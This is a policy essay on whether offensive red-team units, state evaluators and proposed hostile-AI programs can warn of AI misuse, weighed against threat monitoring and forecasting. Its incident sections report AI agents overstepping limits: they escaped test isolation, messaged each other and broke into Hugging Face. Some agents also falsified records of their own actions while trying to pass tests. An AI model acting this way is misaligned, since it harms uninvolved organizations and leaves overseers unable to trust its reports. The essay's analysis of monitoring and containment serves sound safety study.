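# Can Dedicated Offensive Units Give Early Warning of AI Misuse?

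## What offensive units are and what counts as a warning

An offensive unit is a standing team that develops or carries out attacks in controlled conditions to learn what an adversary could do. Several AI companies and governments now use such teams to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They hope to learn what a criminal or hostile state could do with a model before it happens. The question is whether these teams give warning of misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, and whether that warning is early, accurate and acted on.

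The question is already urgent in computer hacking. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, and AISI planted no weak route into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took it over in all 12 runs without human help. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, had failed every time. AISI ran these tests without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and nobody was defending the network. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of a real company,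 the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Four kinds of unit

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team called the Frontier Red Team. Anthropic describes its job as finding the full extent of what current systems can do and anticipating what comes next, to provide evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The team has entered Claude in hacking competitions meant for humans, and has written about biological risk and robots. Its name is a little misleading, because a red team traditionally plays the attacker against its own side's systems, plans or assumptions. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, writes that Google's teams do this to prepare an organization for real attackers. Anthropic's team studies the wider question of what a model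 could do in anybody's hands. Its advantage is that it can work on its own company's models before release and without their safeguards, which an outside tester can do only if the developer agrees. But it cannot examine a competitor's unreleased model this way, and it does not know what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

AISI is the main example of a civilian state evaluator. The British government founded it in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, by AISI's own count. It can put models from rival companies through the same test, which no company is well placed to do. It relies on working with the developers for early access. Its American counterpart is weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the body has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent head, and has been renamed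 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has also stopped publishing its research.

Military and intelligence red teams can test a model against targets that no company or civilian body may touch. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, and Cyber Command, the military's arm for computer warfare, have the same head. They also share a new task force on using companies' models on highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. In a government test in June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in classified systems within hours, an official said in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Cyber Command also plans to test the strongest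 models from any country, its chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That would include Chinese models. These agencies can compare test results with intelligence on what adversaries are attempting, but they may see new American models later than the companies do. Defense One (2026) points out that "access" can mean anything from using a company's online service to running a copy inside a government facility. The official it quoted did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased system.

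The fourth kind of unit is a proposal. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, that governments should go far beyond checking companies' products and deliberately build hostile AI to learn how to defend against it. Such a unit could study systems that the other kinds have little reason to build. It could start with a particular harm and train a system to cause it, whereas a product tester starts with a commercial model and assesses how much harm it could do.

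No single team sees the whole threat, because companies have the models while governments have the classified information. War on the Rocks calls this a critical gap in understanding.

### What a test can establish

Most of these teams rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the most out of a model through tools, prompts or further training. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time or different prompts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

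A successful run can also overstate a model's ability. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, that AISI had turned off one Windows defence for technical reasons, and that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to reach. The choice of test matters too, because any claim about what a model can do rests on what it did on a particular test, with a particular amount of help. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones on a different set of tasks, which use real software and hardware.

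Uplift, a separate measurement, is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available to them. Anthropic's team once ran a harmless version, testing how much Claude helped staff carry out complex tasks with a robot dog. CSIS compares uplift to a ladder on which each attacker already has some rungs, such as money, skill, materials or staff, and the model adds others. The same model may greatly help a trained expert who lacks one skill but do very little for a novice who lacks a laboratory. A state program may already have everything it needs. AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy, where the models worked alone, so the result does not show how much a human attacker would gain.

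Some developers use such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they promise stronger safeguards. One criterion for "Critical", OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached this threshold, and AISI's results support that judgement. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then released the model with tighter limits on risky security help and extra vetting for users who wanted more help.

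### When a result becomes a warning

In *(Re)defining Warning*, a paper from the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2023) defines a warning as "an explicit communication about a potentially adverse change in the threat environment", which has to persuade a decision-maker and prompt a decision. Proctor adopts an axiom from Cynthia Grabo, one of the first scholars of the subject, that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and the policymaker knows it is a warning. By that standard, a test result that stays in the laboratory does not count, and neither does an accurate blog post that no official reads. Timing also matters, because a late warning is useless and an early one can arrive before any countermeasure is feasible. If nothing happens for a while after an early warning, officials will discount the next one.

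American agencies long divided warning into strategic and tactical. In the Cold War, strategic warning meant notice before a Soviet nuclear attack, and tactical warning meant notice between launch and impact. Later writers attached time periods to the terms, such as six months to two years for strategic warning and days to weeks for tactical warning. Proctor would drop the periods, because threats mature at very different speeds and because an agency can use a time limit to claim a subject or get rid of one. Proctor would also rather not treat the two as fixed categories.

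The distinction between strategic and tactical warning is still useful for AI if it rests on the content of the warning. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is becoming possible or likely, without specifying the time, place or attacker. Tactical warning is notice of a particular attack that someone is preparing or has begun. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, in The American Conservative, reports a strategic warning from June 2026, when the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that they expected frontier models to transform offensive hacking within months. Offensive units can rarely give tactical warning, because their laboratory runs don't show who is preparing an attack or what the attack will be.

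Capability tests also don't measure intent. They measure what an attacker could do with a model, not whether anyone wants to do it. Fabian expects ransomware gangs to adopt AI agents eagerly, because they rely on attacking many targets and can tolerate mistakes. Spies who have spent months getting into one network have reason to hold back, since an unpredictable agent might expose them. Both groups could use the same model, and its test score would be the same in either case.

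A finding about a current model also deserves a different amount of trust from a forecast about later ones, though officials often put both in one paragraph. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported the finding that the model could exploit poorly secured systems, and forecast that more models with such abilities were likely to follow. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could therefore have measured each model accurately and still underestimated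 the pace of progress.

### From capability to defence

Between a dangerous capability and a defence that works there are six links, and a warning can fail at any of them.

1. The capability exists: some model, with suitable tools, can do the harmful thing.
2. The unit finds it. For that it needs access to the model, the right attack in mind and enough elicitation.
3. The unit reports it to someone with the power to respond.
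4. That person believes it.
5. Someone acts on it, by fixing software, restricting a model or spending money.
6. The defence is ready before the first misuse.

The chances of failure at each link add up quickly. Suppose a capability exists and each of the other five links holds four times in five, independently of the rest. Then the whole chain holds 0.8⁵ of the time, or about one time in three.

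The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how different audiences can get the same warning at different times. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published its safety assessment of the model on 17 November. AISI's public account followed on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Alongside it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organizations. Organizations such as hospitals and banks therefore received the warning in December.

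That clock can be written as a formula. Usable lead time is the time between a warning and the first misuse, minus the time needed to put a defence in place:

**L = (M − W) − D**

M is the date of the first misuse, W is the date of the warning, and D is the time the defence takes, including the time people spend deciding on it.

In an invented example, a unit discovers in month 0 that a new model can break into a common type of office software. It reports this in month 1, and criminals first use the method in month 10. The software's owners need one month to decide and five to install a fix, so D is 6 and L = (10 − 1) − 6 = 3, which means the fix is in place three months before the first attack. In a second version, the unit makes the same discovery in month 0, but officials keep the report secret until month 4, and the owners, who have received similar warnings before, take four months to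 decide. D is now 9 and L = (10 − 4) − 9 = −3, so criminals can use the method for three months before the fix is in place. A warning with a negative L still has some value because the fix ends the attacks sooner than it otherwise would have, but the first victims have no protection.

Real values of M are hard to predict. One marker is when open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up with the closed models that the units test first. AISI put that gap at about seven months on The Last Ones, though the headline figure in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* is four months. In August 2026, Fabian expected open models to match that month's frontier hacking abilities within 6 to 12 months. If attackers wait for an open model and use it at once, a warning on the day of the closed model's release gives defenders about seven months by AISI's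 estimate, so a defence that takes a year has a lead time of minus five months. Defenders have less time if attackers get hold of a closed model, and more, perhaps indefinitely, if attackers are content with their old methods.

### The points in dispute

Disagreements about offensive units are mostly about four questions. One is whether the units see threats first. A company team gets a new model before outsiders do, but attackers can find new uses for old models, and Fabian concedes that there is little concrete intelligence so far on what attackers are building. Another is whether capability predicts use, or whether money, habit and fear of getting caught matter more. A third is whether the units overestimate or underestimate danger. A team whose job is to find danger may exaggerate it, but AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026, and its chief executive said that Zero Energy should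 have held out for much longer. The last is whether anyone acts on a warning, and soon enough for L to be above zero.

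## The case for building the attack first

Zelikow and colleagues, who all have government experience, make the main case for having governments build hostile AI in their essay. Philip Zelikow directed the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sat on California's Supreme Court. Eric Schmidt ran Google and later chaired a national commission on AI and security. Jason Matheny headed the US intelligence agencies' research arm before leading the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

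The essay argues that companies and enemies build AI for different purposes. A hostile state could train a system on data that no company has, such as military records, police files or readings from its own sensors, and for a use that has no market. Testing whether a commercial chatbot refuses dangerous requests reveals little about such a system. Companies are also badly placed to study such systems, because the work is unlikely to make money and they lack classified intelligence about what enemies are attempting. Governments have that intelligence, but in December 2024 they lacked the technical teams and computers. The essay therefore proposes a partnership in which companies supply most of the expertise and computers.

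More controversially, Zelikow and colleagues expect that much of the work will need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm", which government-approved teams would build under heavy guard. They argue that nobody can work out the danger on paper, because a technology's pioneers are often the people most surprised by its later uses. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow compared AI to nuclear fission. Because governments did not try to ban fission research, he said, they had a duty to stay at the front of it and learn what weapons it allowed before an enemy did.

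Building the attack should also help with the defence. The analogy is to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle a dangerous virus, and sometimes create one, to protect people from it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) offers some evidence for this in AI. The company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get dangerous information out of its model, and found that changes in training and filters on the model's answers reduced the harmful output.

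But the vaccine analogy is limited, because a vaccine protects people whoever releases the virus, but a filter on Claude does nothing against a model that a hostile state has trained itself. The useful defences against such a state are outside the model, such as repaired software, stronger encryption or medical stockpiles. An offensive unit can show which of these to build first, but others usually have to build them.

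### Learning what to look for

Zelikow and colleagues add that building such models may be the best way to learn which signs indicate that others are building them. A team that has done the work knows which data, equipment, specialists and trials are essential, and which of these an outsider could detect. Intelligence services can then look for those signs. This would partly make up for the inability of laboratory tests to show who is preparing an attack.

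The passage gives no example of an indicator, but a useful one would need to be much more common at hostile laboratories than at innocent ones. Suppose intelligence analysts are watching 1,000 foreign laboratories, of which 50 are building AI for attacks. If 80% of the hostile laboratories (40) and 10% of the innocent ones (95) make a certain purchase, a laboratory that makes it has about a 30% chance of being hostile (40 out of 135), up from 5%. If 40% of the innocent laboratories make the same purchase, the chance is only about 10% (40 out of 420).

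An offensive unit can estimate the 80% from its own experience, but it learns much less about how often innocent laboratories show the same sign, and the result depends heavily on that rate. Large purchases of chips and electricity would be poor indicators, because every big AI company makes them. The argument is also stronger for states than for small groups. Zelikow and colleagues expect criminals to retrain open models, and a few people doing that on rented computers would leave little for a spy to find.

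### The companies' version

AI companies argue more narrowly that they are building powerful models anyway and can test them before anybody else. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the leading models spend months inside a company before release, and suggests that defenders use this time as an "adaptation buffer" to prepare. According to Futurism, Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Bloomberg that the team knew Mythos was different "within hours" of getting it.

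Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company then used the buffer. In April it held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers had already fixed it. Anthropic hurried because it expected other developers' models to have the same abilities soon.

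The companies' other argument is that this work helps them plan. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that Anthropic plans its tests and commits to capability thresholds in advance. This shortens D, the time a defence takes in the formula for usable lead time, because the company has made part of the decision before the result comes in. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its models were still below the threshold for its next level of safeguards but were getting close, mainly because of their knowledge of biology. It said it was investing to have the safeguards ready. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them.

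That is a reasonable example of a timely warning, but the company was warning itself about its own product, and its threshold does not bind competitors. Companies also don't always know enough to write the test. That is why the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude's nuclear knowledge itself on classified systems. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour such testing, since it writes that the work helps it move "faster, not slower". It has since announced that Cuéllar will join the company.

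In the latest example, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography that keeps internet traffic secret. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. Both clearly believed their own warning, because they moved up their switch to newer standards without these weaknesses from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time the early access gained.

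### When a test escapes

Objections to this work can concern the harm and expense it causes, or how early, accurate and believable its warnings are. A government may decide to accept a lot of harm and expense, but it has no reason to do so if the warnings are bad.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of the harm that building the attack first can cause. OpenAI (2026) explained that month that it had been testing the hacking skills of several models and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, should have had no access to the internet or to each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that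 evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI was set up to find dangers in its models and found early signs of one, but the information did not reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running such monitors on these tests.

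After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them led to unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the test machines connected to the internet. Six runs is about one in 23,500, a low rate that still produces several cases when a company does this many runs. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

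The reply is to contain the tests better. OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its test systems more strictly and made monitoring compulsory for tests of its strongest models that use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures need not distort the results, since a monitor can watch a model without limiting what it does. But they are expensive, and in late August OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

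Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the summer's incidents as warning shots from which people can learn with little harm done, but it calls for caution because effective safeguards are still lacking. OpenAI did conclude from the break-in that abilities seen in simulations carry over to real systems, but the organizations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Zelikow and colleagues propose building hostile models, and losing control of a model trained to cause harm could be much worse than losing control of one that was cheating on a test.

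The cheating does affect the value of the warning, because if agents can pass without doing the task, the score does not measure what the testers think it does. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. The figure is approximate because METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. Still, evaluators judge a model largely from such records, and better containment of the test would not stop agents from falsifying them.

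### When somebody steals the product

The best-known theft of an offensive tool was from the NSA. The agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and written code to exploit it. The Washington Post reported that the agency used the code for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, which it did only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Many computers still lacked the fix 59 days after Microsoft issued it.

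Theft affects the value of the warning as well as the risk of producing it. A warning is useful if it comes well before M, the date of the first misuse, but a stolen tool can bring that date forward, and the unit would then have helped create the threat it was meant to warn about.

Defenders of offensive units can fairly answer that the NSA kept the flaw secret because it wanted to use it. A unit that existed only to warn would have told Microsoft at once, and most computer owners would have had years to fix the flaw before thieves stole the tool that exploited it. This answer is good for individual software flaws but poor for a whole AI model, because no repair can remove the abilities of a stolen copy.

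Security at AI companies does not yet justify much confidence. RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models, and only the fifth should stop the world's most capable attackers. AI Frontiers notes that Google placed its Gemini 2.5 model at level two, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Zelikow and colleagues accept that their proposal would probably need level five. They cite RAND's judgement that companies cannot reach that level without substantial government help, so the security has to be in place before the hostile model is built.

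A broader reply is that enemies will make the same discoveries anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser to this effect in their joint statement. The reply is convincing for cryptography, because the weaknesses were already in the mathematics and anybody might find them. It is less convincing for a model built to do harm, which exists only because somebody decided to build it.

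### When defence looks like attack

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans weapons and delivery devices designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American projects, including Project Bacchus, that explored what an enemy could do with germ weapons. In one project, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs.

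The Bush administration called the work defensive and fully consistent with the treaty. Critics answered that the treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for protective research, and some officials in the previous administration had shared that worry. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure each other. In 2004, three specialists raised a similar objection to plans for a new biodefence centre in Maryland, warning that other countries would see some of the centre's threat assessment as weapons development. One of them was James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty.

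Research that an enemy mistakes for a weapons program can give it a reason to start or continue its own. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet Union's illegal germ-weapons program, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had one too, until he toured their sites in December 1991.

AI has no equivalent treaty to break, but the suspicion would be understandable. Just Security cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations. A foreign government that learns the NSA is testing a model cannot tell whether the agency is studying a threat or preparing an attack. Zelikow and colleagues would keep civilian institutes in the lead, work with allies and share general safety lessons more widely. In the Hoover interview, Zelikow was willing to discuss AI safety with China but not to let it into the group studying the most dangerous capabilities.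 That limits how much the arrangement could reassure a rival, because the rival would be worried about the secret work.

The main harm from building hostile AI for defense is mistrust, and perhaps an arms race. But it also weakens the case for indicators, because a defensive unit needs much the same data, computers and trials as a weapons program. In the example of the 1,000 laboratories, every country that sets up such a unit adds to the number of innocent laboratories that show the suspicious sign, which makes the sign less useful to everyone watching for it.

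## Three alternatives to relying on offensive units

A government that thinks building attacks is too dangerous or too provocative can prepare for misuse in three other ways. It can watch what attackers are doing, ask outside forecasters what to expect, or spend the money on defences and on the officials who have to respond. Supporters of each approach think offensive units put their effort in the wrong place.

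### Watching real attackers

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) splits the likelihood of misuse into three stages: Plausibility, Performance and Observed use. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful thing even once, and red teams usually work at this stage. Performance is how well the system does it, including its reliability, its cost and whether it beats the tools attackers already have. Observed use is whether anyone uses the system this way in the real world.

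A positive result at one stage does not guarantee one at the next. In 2023, MIT students got chatbots to suggest four germs that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but Goldstein and Sastry point out that the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it established plausibility but showed very little about performance. The political scientists Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. A campaign of fake letters from voters could therefore work well, but the experiment gave no evidence that anyone was running one.

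Neither kind of result measures intent, and testers may wrongly assume that adversaries would use a system the way the testers would. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

Goldstein and Sastry propose that investigators record how people misuse a system, who they are and how often they do it. Testers might worry, for example, that terrorists will ask a model to design a new chemical weapon. Investigators might instead find that terrorists are using the model to plan the timing of an ordinary attack, or that the people asking about chemicals work for a poorly equipped state, and each finding would call for a different defence.

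Companies can do some of this from their own records. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of computer attackers' goals at each stage, called tactics, and their techniques for reaching them.

The results look quite different from those of a whole-network test such as Zero Energy. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to write malicious software, which is mostly preparation. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is going from one computer to another inside a network they have already entered. Over the year, use of Claude shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. Searches for user accounts there rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while phishing (sending deceptive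 messages to get in) fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user poses, the help the model gave and the actual or potential harm. They added these instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built a working weapon but had no known victim would not score zero. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activities it could describe in enough detail, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

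Investigators who watch attackers can also miss things, because they sort what they see into categories drawn up for earlier attacks. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its advantage came from software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. Zero Energy tests whether a model can work through a whole attack alone, so the testers were measuring something important that ATT&CK did not cover.

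Still, attackers have done much without the models that worry testers most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Only one case involved its strongest models, and that was an attempt to copy their abilities by training another model on their answers. In the rest, attackers used models that Anthropic sells more widely. This only weakly supports the view that capability is a poor guide to use, because Anthropic had restricted access to its strongest models and put extra safeguards on them, so attackers may have wanted them and failed to get them.

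Google can observe more than how people use its own model, because its security staff also investigate break-ins at other organizations. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports, described attackers using AI to work faster on research, deception and malicious software. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing use on an industrial scale. In September, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Google's researchers now assumed every attacker made some use of AI. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a move from basic prompts to groups of AI agents that act on their own. Capability tests had given reason to expect these developments but could not have established that they were happening.

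#### The reply: use comes too late

Somebody usually has to suffer the first attack before investigators can notice it. If they notice a new kind of attack two months after it begins and the defence takes another six months, the usable lead time is minus eight months.

There are exceptions. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a summary by a member of Google's team, reports the team's first case of a criminal using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminal planned to use it widely. Finding the exploit early gave tactical warning, which Google thinks may have prevented the attack.

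A warning that comes after the first attack can still reach most victims before they are attacked. Anthropic found that the method behind the November 2025 spying campaign had spread within a year to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. An organization that read about the campaign in November had some months to prepare before ordinary criminals took up the method. Watching for misuse therefore works well for crimes that attackers repeat many times, but badly for a biological attack, where the first case could be the catastrophe. It also works poorly against people who run open models on their own computers, because no company has a record of what they ask.

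### Forecasting from outside

Outside forecasters can look further ahead than testers or investigators, and they don't need a dangerous model to do it. If they are right, their warning comes years before the capability exists, which leaves time for defences that are slow to build. They also give dates and probabilities that anyone can check later, while laboratories' warnings are often too vague to be proved wrong.

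The simplest method is to extend a trend line. The forecaster measures the same ability in successive models and works out how long it takes to double. If the doubling time stays the same, the future value is

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)**

H₀ is the value now, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, this is a straight line.

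Small errors in d change the forecast a lot. Suppose the best model can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert one hour, and the concern is tasks that take 20 hours. Models would need about 4.3 doublings to reach that level. This would take about 35 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, but only about 20 months at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. An official who had planned a defence around the older estimate would have over a year less to prepare than expected.

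Forecasting tournaments are useful for questions where there is no clear trend to extrapolate. Organizers write a question, such as whether a model will pass a certain score by the end of 2027, and set a closing date and an exact rule for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities and can update them. Organizers score everyone once the answer is known, and over many questions they learn whose judgement to trust. Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly placed near the top, mostly on questions about politics and world events. Organizers often combine many forecasts, for instance by taking the median, because individual errors partly cancel out.

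#### The virology forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to AI and biology in its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The institute then asked how the risk would change if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. For that ability, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%.

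Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. These participants were wrong by at least five years about an ability they considered dangerous. A government that relied on their forecasts would have thought it had years to prepare when it had none, whereas running the test on the newest model would have shown that the ability already existed.

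Forecasters underestimated models' test scores, but they may have overestimated how much such abilities help people in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a controlled trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether access to AI improved people's laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests that they had expected the AI to help more.

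#### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares a wider set of forecasts, including his own for an expert panel he joined in August 2025, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
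| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
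| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well. This counts against the argument that outsiders are more reliable because they have nothing to sell.

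Trend extrapolation was more accurate than the forecasters. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but progress stayed on the faster trend, so he would have done better by extending it. He also treated gains in test scores as additive when he should have treated them as proportional. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

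Some forecasts overestimated progress, and others were right. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was moderately too fast overall, with real progress at 70% to 90% of its pace, though it underestimated revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Rapid gains in AI's abilities need not bring rapid change elsewhere.

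All this evidence comes from a single period in which progress sped up, which makes anyone who extrapolated the steepest trend look better than they should. The same method would produce false alarms if progress slowed. Todd was also assessing his own predictions, though he reports his misses plainly.

#### The reply: forecasters need the tests

Forecasting from trends depends on accurate measurements, and offensive units make many of them. Without AISI's tests, there would be no estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks. So forecasting can replace some of what officials do with test results, but not the tests themselves.

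Warning also depends on questions that forecasters have had little practice with. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which makes good forecasts cheap and quick. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", as an unsolved problem. An official deciding whether to allow a model's release needs this kind of forecast. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because if A never happens, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast, and if A does happen, nobody can observe whether B would have happened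 without A.

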